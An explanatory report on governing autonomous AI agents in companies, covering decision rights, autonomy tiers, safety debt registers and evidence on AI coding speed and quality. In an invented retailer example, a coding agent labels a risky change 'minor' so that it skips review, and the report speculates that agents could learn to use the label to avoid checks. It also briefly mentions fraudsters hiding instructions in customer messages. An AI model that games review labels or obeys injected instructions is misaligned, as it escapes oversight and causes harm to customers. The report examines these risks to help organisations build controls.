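# Governing autonomous AI inside organisations: decision rights, controls and safety debt

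## What does an organisation hand over when it lets AI act on its own?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through software tools. The tools are mostly ordinary business software, such as a payment service, a customer database, an email account or the system that puts new code on a live website. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices and write programs, and the AI laboratories that train the underlying models use them on their own code. Governing agents inside an organisation means deciding which actions they may take without approval, who answers for the results, and how a person with the power to stop them learns that something has gone wrong.

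### Suggesting and acting

When a chatbot only suggests refunds, an employee decides whether to issue each one and can catch a bad suggestion before any money moves. If the company connects the same model to its payment service, the same output pays out €40 without an employee's approval. The model is no more intelligent than before, but the company has given it the authority to make payments, which the employee used to exercise.

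Subbarayalu, a technology consultant at PwC, writes in *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI*, "The organization is acting whenever an agent takes action." He describes an insurer whose agent confirmed to a customer, in writing, a protection that the customer's policy did not include. The agent had the access to check the policy, but nobody had specified what it could confirm to a customer or what it should do when it could not verify a detail. A human reviewer found the mistake three weeks later. The essay names no insurer and cites no record, so the case is only an illustration, but it distinguishes the ability to act from the authority to act, which are easy to confuse.

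That authority is a decision right, which is the recognised authority of a named person, group or system to make a given kind of decision. A refund clerk's decision rights are rarely written out in full. They are set by a job description, some training, and the clerk's habit of asking a colleague when a case looks odd. An agent starts with its instructions and the permissions of its login. When the instructions don't cover a case, those permissions tend to determine what the agent may do.

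*From systems of record to systems of trust* (Sharma, 2026), an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, argues that boards are reallocating decision rights to agents while keeping governance built for human judgement. Sharma says a company can outsource execution but remains liable for the outcome, and that "a named executive must own the consequence". The company here is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work, whether or not it built the model.

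How much a deployer hands over depends on two separate choices: what the system can do, and how far it acts without human involvement. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) makes this distinction and arranges what a system can do on a scale. At the lowest level, a model only drafts and summarises text that someone supplies. The next levels let it use tools in a sealed environment, then read outside sources without changing them, then make changes that are easy to undo, such as creating a draft or a pending record. At the highest level, it can make final submissions, change authoritative records and make payments.

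The scale depends on reversibility, meaning how easily and completely someone can undo an action's effects. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. For example, a manager's signature on a payment does not make the money easier to recover. They also argue that how independently an agent acts and which actions it can take should constrain each other. An agent that acts alone gives people less chance to correct its errors, so it should have fewer consequential actions open to it. They apply this design reasoning to two public-sector examples but offer no measurements to support it. The reasoning explains why deployers set autonomy tiers, which are defined levels of freedom for different actions, instead of trusting an agent with every action or none.

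### One refund and one code change

In this invented example, which uses round figures, an online retailer has a refund agent that handles 10,000 refunds a month. They average €40 each, or €400,000 in total. The retailer also has a coding agent that proposes changes to its software and deploys them to live systems. A customer writes to say that a kettle arrived cracked.

1. Months earlier the head of customer service wrote a refund policy, and an engineer turned it into instructions for the agent. Two people decided something here, though neither had this kettle in mind.
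2. The agent reads the message and classes it as damage in transit. No employee decides.
3. The agent looks up the order and judges that the policy covers it. The policy does not mention whether the customer must send a photograph, and the agent does not ask for one. In effect the retailer now refunds damage without proof, a rule that nobody made.
4. The payment service compares the amount with a cap of €200. A finance manager chose the cap last year. Nobody decides about this refund.
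5. The agent pays €40 and emails the customer. The company has committed itself.
6. At the end of the month the finance team sees a total. Unless sampling individual refunds is somebody's job, nobody ever decides whether this one was right.

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from an MIT research centre (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), splits a decision into three parts: framing (defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success), acting, and learning from the outcome. The retailer meant to hand over only the acting. Because the rule about photographs was missing, it also handed over part of the framing, and it made no one responsible for learning from the outcome.

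Sebastian and colleagues' example of doing this deliberately is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company with more than fifty agents in operation in early 2026. Its leaders first set one constraint, that the company could never get a customer's price wrong, and used it to decide which customer interactions an agent could handle and which needed a person. Before an agent goes live, it must have a named business owner who is accountable for its outcomes and for what the company learns from them. The briefing draws on thirty interviews at nine companies, and One New Zealand approved some of the material about itself, so the briefing shows how executives describe their arrangements but not whether those arrangements prevent losses.

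The code change starts with a person's decision, when a developer asks the coding agent to make the returns page load faster. The agent chooses which files to edit and removes a slow step that checks whether an order has already had a refund. Nobody asked for or considered that removal. The automated tests pass because the team never wrote one for double refunds. A colleague would normally read the change next, but in the spring the team lead let the agent's "minor" changes skip review to clear a backlog, and the agent has labelled this one minor, so nobody makes a decision at this step either. The release system puts the new code in front of every customer, and by the evening the refund agent is paying some people twice.

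An engineer first has to hear about the problem, and can then restore the old code within minutes. Restoring the code does not recover the second payments, so reversibility has to cover an action's effects as well as the action itself.

The retailer had four safeguards: the cap on refunds, the tests, the colleague's review and the ability to restore old code. Each is a control layer, meaning a human or technical safeguard that can prevent, catch or undo a harmful action. In this case, each payment was too small to trigger the cap, the tests could not detect the fault, and the review had an exception, so the retailer had to rely on the engineer.

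The exception had a sensible motive. Software teams work by iteration, which means they repeatedly change something, look at the result and change it again. A coding agent can shorten the time it takes to write code, but it doesn't by itself shorten the time a colleague needs to read it, so changes pile up waiting for review.

### The price of checking and of not checking

If an employee spent three minutes checking each of 10,000 refunds a month, the checks would take 500 hours, the work of about three full-time staff, and customers would have to wait. Larger deployers face the same problem at greater volume. The consultancy Bain observes that most companies' AI controls consist of documents and meetings, which do not scale to hundreds of agents acting thousands of times a day. *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 75% of the 1,667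 senior executives surveyed, all responsible for AI, said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. That figure includes both pointless delays and delays that prevented harm.

Scattered mistakes hardly justify the cost of checking every refund. If 1% of refunds are wrong, the retailer loses €4,000 a month, which is probably less than the wages of three reviewers. Repeated mistakes are more dangerous, because an agent that misreads the policy makes the same error in every similar case until somebody notices, whereas a clerk's misreading affects only that clerk's cases. If the retailer took three weeks to notice, as Subbarayalu's insurer did, it would issue about 7,000 refunds worth €280,000 in that time, some of them wrong in the same way.

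Checking every action might not help either. Sharma imagines a purchasing agent that renegotiates contracts for small savings until a critical supplier collapses. Each renegotiation is within the agent's instructions, so a reviewer looking at one contract at a time would have approved them all.

So deployers make exceptions to clear a backlog, and these tend to stay because withdrawing them is extra work that usually nobody is responsible for. Subbarayalu describes a marketing agent that kept its access to live customer data for three months after its campaign ended, because no one shut it down. Subbarayalu also describes an agent set up only to read and summarise, which gained the ability to notify outside partners when someone connected a new system. These cases are unsourced too.

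Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has better data on how permission widens. It covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this pattern as a move from approving steps to watching the work, so carelessness is not the only explanation. The data do not show how often users tighten permissions again, so the claim that exceptions stay rests mostly on practitioners' experience and on the incentives. An exception that remains after the reason for it has gone leaves the company with weaker safeguards than it claims to have, and the eventual cost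 of closing that gap is safety debt.

### Buying an agent and building one

The retailer bought its agents. It can set caps, cut off access, rewrite instructions or cancel the contract, but it did not train the model, and its supplier can change the product. A refund agent that behaved well in March may be running on a different model in April. Bain lists a silently updated tool, a compromised connector and a model changed without notice as weaknesses that a buyer inherits.

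A laboratory that runs its own models is both developer and deployer. It controls when a model changes and can retrain or withhold one that misbehaves. But its agents may work on the software used to build later models and products, so an unnoticed error can reach every customer. The laboratory also judges the safety of a system it wants to use and sell. Anthropic reports that its staff's interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may well have earned that trust, but Anthropic was measuring its own employees' use of its own product, and a higher success rate does not show that the agent caused no harmful side effects.

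### How many organisations have let agents act

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion say their organisation is scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. Among respondents at the large organisations, 31% report scaling coding agents. The online survey, run in May and June 2026, drew 1,719 self-selected respondents from 97 countries, so these are shares of respondents, not of firms. The figures may also include agents whose every action a person approves.

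*Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (News Anyway, 2026) summarises a survey of 501 senior US business leaders, in which 42% were testing small numbers of agents, 43% were expanding their use and 15% were running many agents together at scale. These shares add up to 100%, so they include no companies without agents. They show how far adopters have got but can't be used to estimate how common adoption is.

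Official statistics look much lower, and they cover AI of any kind, including a tool that drafts an email for someone else to send.

- In the United States, between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed about 117,000 responses to the same survey and found that 66% of the firms using AI used it solely to assist with tasks. Only around 10% of the businesses contacted had replied.
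- Britain's official statistics office, the ONS, puts AI use at 35% of businesses with ten or more employees in June 2026. One in ten of those users calls its use extensive, which works out at 3.5% of such businesses.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. According to the ONS, estimates of AI use differ partly because executives report any use within the firm, while lower estimates tend to capture direct use by workers or particular functions. Estimates also depend on the size of the firms sampled.

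Small executive polls deserve less weight. Each quarter, the accountancy firm KPMG surveys leaders of US companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, 130 of them in the second half of 2025. The trade site CIO Dive reported that more than two in five companies were deploying agents in the third quarter. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) put the share at 26% in the fourth. A random sample of 130 would have a margin of error of about eight points, so a fall of more than fourteen points in three months more likely reflects a different mix of respondents or a different question than companies ceasing to use their agents.

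Far more companies use AI agents than permit them to act. PYMNTS, which publishes research on payments and business technology, found that 89% of large US companies use agentic AI but only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. Tata Consultancy Services, which sells IT services, surveyed more than 1,300 leaders in 25 countries and found that 10% of organisations allowed agents to make decisions in several business functions without human sign-off, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.

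These findings all come from questionnaires. Anthropic also looked at behaviour, in a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who build on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made those classifications, and the data came from one supplier and did not include any later review in customers' own systems. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files many times before anything reaches a customer. The invented refund agent makes perhaps four calls per case. It looks up the order and checks the policy, then pays the refund and sends an email, both of which are hard to take back.

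## What is safety debt, and how can it be tracked?

When the retailer's team lead let the coding agent's minor changes skip review, the team cleared its backlog, but the retailer no longer had a check on those changes. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the problems such shortcuts cause later. With safety debt, those problems can include harm to people who had no part in the decision.

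### Borrowing time

*The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on a program for managing short-term investments, likens releasing the first version of a piece of code to borrowing money. A little debt helps by getting the product to customers sooner, provided the programmers soon rewrite the code. Until they do, every minute they spend on code that isn't quite right counts as interest, and Cunningham warned that the interest could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. He wasn't against borrowing, though. The alternative was to work out the entire program in detail before writing any of it, which he called payment "up-front and in-full". That didn't suit WyCash, because its market kept producing new kinds of security and its customers valued quick changes at least as much as a good fit with their current needs.

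In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video, Cunningham said the metaphor was about writing code that reflects a partial understanding as well as possible, so that programmers can later see what they were thinking and change it. He rejected many programmers' reading of it as writing bad code now and tidying it up later. Debt in his sense is the difference between the understanding reflected in the program and what the team has since learned. A team can accumulate it without being careless, as the retailer did when its refund policy left out photographs because nobody had thought of them.

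Cunningham's correction also matters in practice, because repayment depends on someone being able to reconstruct the original reasoning. If the team lead wrote nothing down, her successor will see that minor changes skip review but won't know whether this was a deliberate policy or a favour to tired colleagues in the spring. Whatever its measured effect on code quality, a coding agent can make this problem worse by producing code faster than anyone on the team can understand it.

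*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to describe how debt is harder to see in systems that learn from data. In ordinary software, engineers can isolate one component and change it alone. A learned model mixes its inputs, so changing one input can alter the influence of all the others. The paper calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Problems often lie in how components interact, and tests of individual components won't find these.

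One common case is a team that uses a model's output without telling the people who run the model. Suppose the retailer's warehouse counts the refund agent's "damaged in transit" labels to decide which courier to drop. When customer service rewrites the agent's instructions, the agent applies the label differently, and the warehouse may drop the wrong courier even though nobody changed the warehouse's software. Even correcting an error can do damage if another system has adapted to the error.

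The damage from this kind of debt can be sudden. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code still in its system. They also concede that technical debt has no strict metric that can be tracked over time. A team's speed doesn't prove that its debt is low, because moving quickly often creates debt whose full effects appear only later.

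Researchers have since found many more varieties. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) reviews 60 studies and identifies 31 types of debt in AI systems, grouped into seven classes by root cause. Twenty-six of its 34 guidelines concern security and only eight concern safety.

### When the missing work is a safeguard

Debt in WyCash was mostly a problem for its programmers, but debt in drone software can cause a drone to fall on someone. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser (2018) introduced the notion of safety debt in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*, while building software to control drones for emergency services. Their system was meant to fly up to 50 drones at once, each at least three metres from the others. The team got several drones flying together early, but trustworthy collision avoidance took repeated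 prototyping and redesign. To continue field tests in the meantime, the team temporarily banned overlapping flight routes.

Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser define safety debt as "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions" that get a working version out before it meets its safety requirements. The rule about routes confined flights to conditions where the drones' inability to avoid each other mattered less, but the requirement was still unmet and stayed on the team's list. At the end of each sprint, a short development period, the team reviewed the open safety requirements with a "Safety Master", who had the final say on whether the product was safe to release. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser created this role so that delivery deadlines would not take priority over safety.

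Another of their gaps arose without anyone deciding to accept it. Human operators had taken over a drone from its software on numerous flights, but when a new operator did so with the throttle fully down, the drone fell 30 metres and broke. Making the drone hover whenever a person takes over was an obvious fix, but it conflicted with an earlier requirement that the person have control immediately. While the team looked for a better solution, it relied on training operators to check their switches. It recorded the training as a short-term measure in its safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to operate. A definition of safety debt based on prioritisation decisions covers this gap only after the crash, once the team knew about it and chose to keep flying.

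The method is quick enough for a small team to use. Before a public river-rescue demonstration, six people spent about two and a half hours listing 66 potential hazards. The team then addressed twelve in the software over three sprints and left many of the others to preflight checks or to outsiders such as the police. But Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser developed the method on a single project, and they point out that no one had tested it on an outside project.

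### A definition for AI systems

In *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, Wallich and Douglas (2026) define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps that have built up between the safety measures an AI system has and those it needs. A gap counts whether or not anyone chose it. A safeguard can fall behind because a team postponed work or because the system outgrew it. Wallich and Douglas are mainly concerned with frontier systems, the most capable AI models. They argue that developers racing to release new abilities often adopt safety measures that won't scale to more advanced and less transparent models.

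They divide the debt into principal, interest and exposure. Principal is the work needed to close the gap now, interest is the extra work that waiting adds, and exposure is the harm that can happen while the gap stays open. For the retailer's missing review, the principal might be the two days an engineer would need to restore the review and write a test for double refunds. The interest is the time somebody will eventually have to spend reading the changes that went live unread. The agent makes 50 minor changes a month, so at ten minutes each this adds about eight hours of work after one month and 50 hours after six, and probably more, because later changes build on earlier ones. The exposure is far larger, since the retailer would lose €400,000 a month if every refund went out twice.

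The exposure from a safety gap and the time needed to repair it can change independently. If the number of refunds doubles at Christmas, the exposure doubles too, but the repair still takes two days. A manager who judged the gap by the repair time would think it trivial.

Wallich and Douglas illustrate the debt with a chatbot that becomes an agent. A company that screens a chatbot's answers for dangerous text may reasonably claim that the chatbot is safe to use. If the company then connects the same model to a payment service, the screening works as well as before, but it examines only text and can miss a harmful payment sent with a harmless message. The company takes on safety debt the day it makes this connection, because its safety claim must now cover payments as well.

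### Why AI safety debt is harder to manage

Unlike a typical borrower, an organisation with safety debt may not know how much it owes, at what rate or to whom. Wallich and Douglas argue that four features of AI systems make safety debt harder to manage than ordinary technical debt.

Capabilities and uses change unpredictably, so a safeguard can become inadequate even if nobody changes it. A simple example arose when the drone team's users asked to launch drones from a boat. The drones had a command that returned them to their launch point, which was sensible on land, but if the boat had moved, the drone would have come down in the river. The team caught the problem because it looked for new hazards at the start of every sprint. The retailer would have to set up a similar routine to catch problems that arise when a supplier replaces the model behind its refund agent.

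Some gaps have no known fix, whereas Cunningham's programmers could repay their debt by rewriting code. For example, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent that reads customers' messages will never obey an instruction a fraudster has hidden in one, so the retailer can't simply budget for closing that gap. It can pay for research or limit what a deceived agent can do.

Much of the harm from safety debt also falls on third parties. Bad code slows down the programmers who put up with it, so they have a reason to clean it up. But if a refund goes to the wrong account, a customer waits for the money, and the team that postponed the safeguard may see nothing unusual in its own figures.

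Finally, adversaries and AI systems may exploit gaps. A fraudster who finds an unguarded route to refunds will use it again and tell others, so the retailer's past losses are a poor guide to its future ones. An AI system can do something similar without malice. The retailer's coding agent avoided review by labelling its change minor. If its training or instructions favour finishing quickly, a capable agent could come to use that label whenever doing so saves time.

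Some of these problems also occur outside AI. Drones endanger bystanders too, and attackers have always looked for weaknesses that software companies were slow to fix. The unsolved science is a more serious problem for the comparison with debt, because nobody can plan to repay an unknown amount. The chance that the system itself will find the gap is also more serious, because the "debt" may then grow more dangerous as the system improves, even if the company does nothing else.

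### How a shortcut becomes normal

People often knowingly leave gaps open. The best-known explanation comes from a disaster that at first seemed to result from simple rule-breaking.

In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). They feared that cold would weaken the O-rings, the rubber seals that keep hot gas inside the boosters. The company's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The shuttle Challenger lifted off at 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the official report made her expect "amoral, calculating managers". But she found in the records an organisation that consistently followed a clear decision-making structure.

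Engineers could inspect the seals only after a flight, so they worked out what had gone wrong and repaired it for the next one, adding a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, but it would have done the same if the seals failed only in unusual cold. Over the years, NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture together make departures from a norm an ordinary part of how an organisation works.

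By the eve of the launch, the burden of proof had also shifted to the engineers, who did not have enough data to persuade the managers that flying was unsafe. If the managers had instead needed enough data to show that flying in such cold was safe, the same shortage would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing at launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, foam losses violated the shuttle's design requirements, but managers came to treat them as a maintenance job between flights. Foam had struck another shuttle only months earlier, and managers kept flying partly because they wanted to finish a section of the International Space Station on time. Vaughan compares the two accidents and stresses how long each took to develop. When a problem develops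 slowly, an organisation has more opportunities to step in, and NASA missed them both times.

Vaughan explains how people interpret warnings, and Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why the warnings keep coming. He describes people as working within three limits. Beyond the first the company goes broke, beyond the second the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. People constantly make small changes to how they work. Management pressure for efficiency and the staff's own wish to save effort both favour changes that lead towards the safety limit, while safety campaigns push the other way. Rasmussen also found that when engineers made one part of a system safer, people often adapted in ways that cancelled the gain.

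His example is the ferry that capsized at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. Decisions about passenger numbers, excess cargo, sailing schedules, berths and the ship's design all contributed. People in different parts of the shipping business made these decisions at different times, each trying to keep costs down. None of them could judge how much protection was left, because that depended on what the others had decided. The retailer's double refunds followed the same pattern, since the cap, the waived reviews and the missing test each look harmless if the other safeguards work.

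Both accounts rest on reconstructions of disasters. Organisations that drifted but corrected themselves or got lucky are rarely studied this way, so nobody can tell from these cases how often drift ends in an accident. Applying the accounts to AI agents is an analogy, but a plausible one, because a team faces the same pressures when it has a backlog and an agent that appears to be doing well.

### The debt card

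Wallich and Douglas propose that organisations keep an AI safety debt register of "debt cards". Each card links a safety claim to the evidence for it and to a decision by the organisation. A safety claim is a statement that must be true for a deployment to be acceptable. Starting from the claim puts the burden of proof on showing that the deployment is safe, as Challenger's engineers needed, because a claim without good evidence counts as a gap even if nothing has gone wrong.

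The evidence entry should state what the evidence doesn't cover and when it was collected, because a test of last spring's model may have little relevance to this autumn's. The card should then give the principal, the interest and the exposure, in money or hours where possible and otherwise in words. It also needs one named owner who must act on it, and a review date so that nobody has to remember to reopen the matter.

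The owner's organisation can make four decisions about a gap:

- It can fix the gap, which means closing it before the system goes any further.
- It can constrain the system so that the gap matters less, as the drone team did with its rule about routes. A constraint helps only if it holds, and if somebody can stop the system before the harm outgrows what the organisation can bear.
- It can invest in discovery, paying for tests or research to learn how large the gap is or how anyone could close it. This reduces no exposure in the meantime, so it often needs a constraint alongside.
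- It can accept the gap temporarily, with a date on which the acceptance ends. Who has the authority to do this is a decision right that the organisation should settle beforehand.

Suppose the retailer's customer service department wants the refund agent to be able to send refunds to a different bank account. About 300 customers a month ask for this because their payment cards expire before the refund arrives, and employees currently make the changes by hand. Before the launch, the retailer fills in this card.

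| Field | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | Refunds go only to accounts that belong to the customer who placed the order. |
| Gap | The agent accepts anyone who writes from the customer's email address and quotes an order number. A thief who has broken into the mailbox has both. |
| Evidence | The agent refused all 200 test requests that lacked an order number. The team that built the agent wrote the tests, nobody tried to deceive it, and the supplier has since changed the model. |
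| Principal | Six weeks of work to build a confirmation step that does not depend on email. |
| Interest | About 300 more changed accounts each month that employees would have to check afterwards. |
| Exposure | Up to €60,000 a month if a thief is behind every request and each refund reaches the €200 cap, plus any later refunds to the same accounts. Customers go without their money until the retailer believes them. |
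| Owner | The head of customer service, by name. |
| Decision | Constrain: the agent prepares the change, and an employee phones the customer on the number already on file before applying it. |
| Review date | Three months after launch, or earlier if the supplier changes the model, the agent gains another tool or a customer reports a missing refund. |

The figure of €60,000 is a ceiling, since 300 thieves a month is unrealistic, but the retailer can still weigh it against the drawbacks of each decision. Fixing the gap first would delay the launch by six weeks. At five minutes per call, the constraint would take 25 hours of staff time a month, compared with 500 hours for checking every refund. Temporary acceptance would take no money or staff time at first, but customers would carry most of the risk.

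Writing the card also reveals a gap in the evidence that a general discussion of the agent's reliability might miss. The 200 successful tests are evidence that the agent asks for an order number, but not that the person who supplies it is the customer.

### What a register would not fix

The proposal comes from a position paper that reports no field trial. Nobody has shown that organisations with a debt register have fewer accidents, or that they keep the register up to date after the first month. The drone project offers some encouragement about the burden of keeping one, but it involved only six people and one product, so its experience may not carry over to a laboratory with hundreds of systems. Only a trial could answer this objection, and it would have to last long enough for the first cards to fall due.

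Many of the costs may also be impossible to quantify. If closing a gap requires a scientific discovery, any figure for the principal is a guess, and a precise-looking guess can do more harm than a blank. Wallich and Douglas claim that their framework treats uncertainty better than existing approaches do. The card partly supports that claim, because "unknown" is a valid entry for the principal and investing in discovery is a decision meant for that case. But nobody can add the cards up. A company with 200 open cards may be more dangerous than one with 50, or it may have looked harder for gaps, so a board should not expect a single figure for its safety debt.

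Wallich and Douglas say that the register would collect safety gaps from the bottom up, a more modest aim that doesn't require a total. Someone could then read the entries together, which no one at Zeebrugge was in a position to do with the decisions made there. If three teams at the retailer had each filed a card, one for the cap, one for the missing test and one for the waived reviews, a person reading all three could have noticed that they bore on the same claim, that the retailer refunds each order only once.

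That depends on the teams filing cards on their own gaps, which they know better than anyone and have the most reason to play down. PSNet (2005), a US health agency's patient-safety site, summarises two causes that Vaughan found at NASA besides schedule pressure. Knowledge was scattered among groups that tended towards secrecy, and people minimised or explained away unwelcome test results. If a manager treated a long list of cards as a sign of a bad team, teams would soon report fewer gaps. Wallich and Douglas present the register as a complement to existing governance, so audits and outside testing would continue and could expose a gap that a team had left out. These checks would help only to the extent that the outsiders have access to the system and know what to look for.

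The people who keep the register may also gain from delay. In a company this is often the executive responsible for the launch, and in an AI laboratory it may be the whole firm, which hopes to sell the model before a competitor does. Appointing safety staff isn't enough to solve this. NASA's shuttle programme had people whose stated mission was to provide checks and balances, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that their silence undermined oversight. Combining the register with other governance also does little to help, because the same executives may control both.

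NASA's history shows another weakness of the register. The managers knew about the seals, discussed them through the proper procedure and accepted the risk. A debt card could have recorded all of that for each flight. A review date forces someone to look at the gap again but does not make them look more critically, so a temporary acceptance can become permanent in practice if people renew it every quarter.

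One remedy, suggested by the drone project, is to give the release decision to someone whose job is safety rather than delivery. An organisation could also keep the register outside the teams that ship products, let any employee add a card, and hold back new features while a card is overdue. For renewals, it could require new evidence and not count an absence of accidents as evidence.

The retailer would need such a rule within three months. By the review date, its employees will have made about 900 phone calls, perhaps without uncovering a single thief, and somebody will suggest dropping the calls. If one request in 300 were fraudulent, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 900, so a clean record can't rule out roughly one theft a month. The record is also weak evidence of how many thieves would try once the calls had stopped, because until then they could expect a phone call.

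## Does faster work with AI lower quality?

Teams usually take on safety debt to save time, so anyone deciding whether to allow it needs to know how speeding up work with AI affects its quality. The best evidence comes from software, because programmers' tools keep a dated record of who wrote each change, who checked it and whether anyone later undid it. So far AI has increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software, and the few measures of visible failure give conflicting results on whether failures have become more common. People also check a smaller share of the work, and the code in some projects has become harder to understand, which is a kind of damage that takes longer to appear.

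### How much of the extra speed reaches users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-adopters may be using AI privately. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of edits, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding unattended agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the packaged versions for users, by 30%.

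The gains shrink on the way to users because people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. Demirer and colleagues model each stage of production as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, code C and human effort H produce output Y:

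Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If C and H both start at 1 and AI doubles C, output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not, and a larger share of them fail to attract even a modest audience. The apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Because the researchers could infer quality only from ratings and downloads, their study is better evidence about where gains in speed are lost than about code quality. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is most of what the retailer's coding agent produces.

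Averages hide large differences between teams. CircleCI (2026) reported that the average number of automated runs its customers used to test and release code rose 59% within a year, while the median team's rise was 4%. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that developers with AI assistants merged 98% more changes and completed 21% more tasks, while their organisations' delivery figures stayed flat. Both companies sell products for managing this problem, so their figures deserve some caution, but they fit the pattern that Demirer and colleagues found.

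### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within twelve months. A change is merged when it is accepted into the company's main code. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes there from January 2024 to April 2026.

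The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and with colleagues' output in the same months. They estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was small and statistically uncertain. This fits an earlier experiment in which AI slowed experienced developers of established open-source projects by 19%.

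Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of changes that undid an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly. The share of changes that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. He et al. call this essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is weak evidence about quality because the company was relaxing its checks at the same time. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the person who submitted it submitted more bug fixes, but also more new features by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general.

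This was close to a best case for AI because it involved one enthusiastic company with many new repositories, where developers chose when to adopt the tools. The company also decided which changes to label as AI-written, and safer changes may have been more likely to get the label.

### What a flat revert rate can rule out

Developers revert a change when somebody notices that it broke something, can tell which change was responsible, and finds it easier to undo than to repair. A change that crashes the website usually meets all three conditions within hours. If AI had added a lot of code to the company's products that failed as soon as it was released, reverts should have become more common within weeks. They had not become more common ten months after the target, which is decent evidence against a quick collapse in quality.

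The revert data is much weaker evidence about slow deterioration. If someone notices a fault after two months, other code may depend on the faulty change, so a developer will probably write a new fix instead of undoing it. AI could also reduce reverts by making new fixes easier to write. At the company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether developers were repairing old faults or new ones. Their two-week test would also miss fixes made by a colleague or made later.

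The retailer's double refunds would have led to a revert. But if the missing check had mattered only for orders paid partly with gift cards, a few customers a week would have received double refunds, the monthly total would have looked normal, and the revert rate would have stayed at zero.

A steady failure rate can also hide a growing number of failures. If 2% of changes go wrong, a team that makes 40 changes a day has four failures in a five-day week. At 80 changes a day it has eight, and customers are exposed to twice as many failures. At He and colleagues' company, reverts per developer rose by about 40%, even though reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes.

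Small teams also have trouble telling a drop in quality from chance. The retailer's coding agent makes 50 minor changes a month, so a 2% failure rate would produce about three reverts in three months. If the failure rate doubled, the team should expect six reverts but would still have a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer.

Other measures could detect slower damage:

- The team can trace each fault back to the change that introduced it, however late the fault appears, and compare AI-written with other changes after six months or a year.
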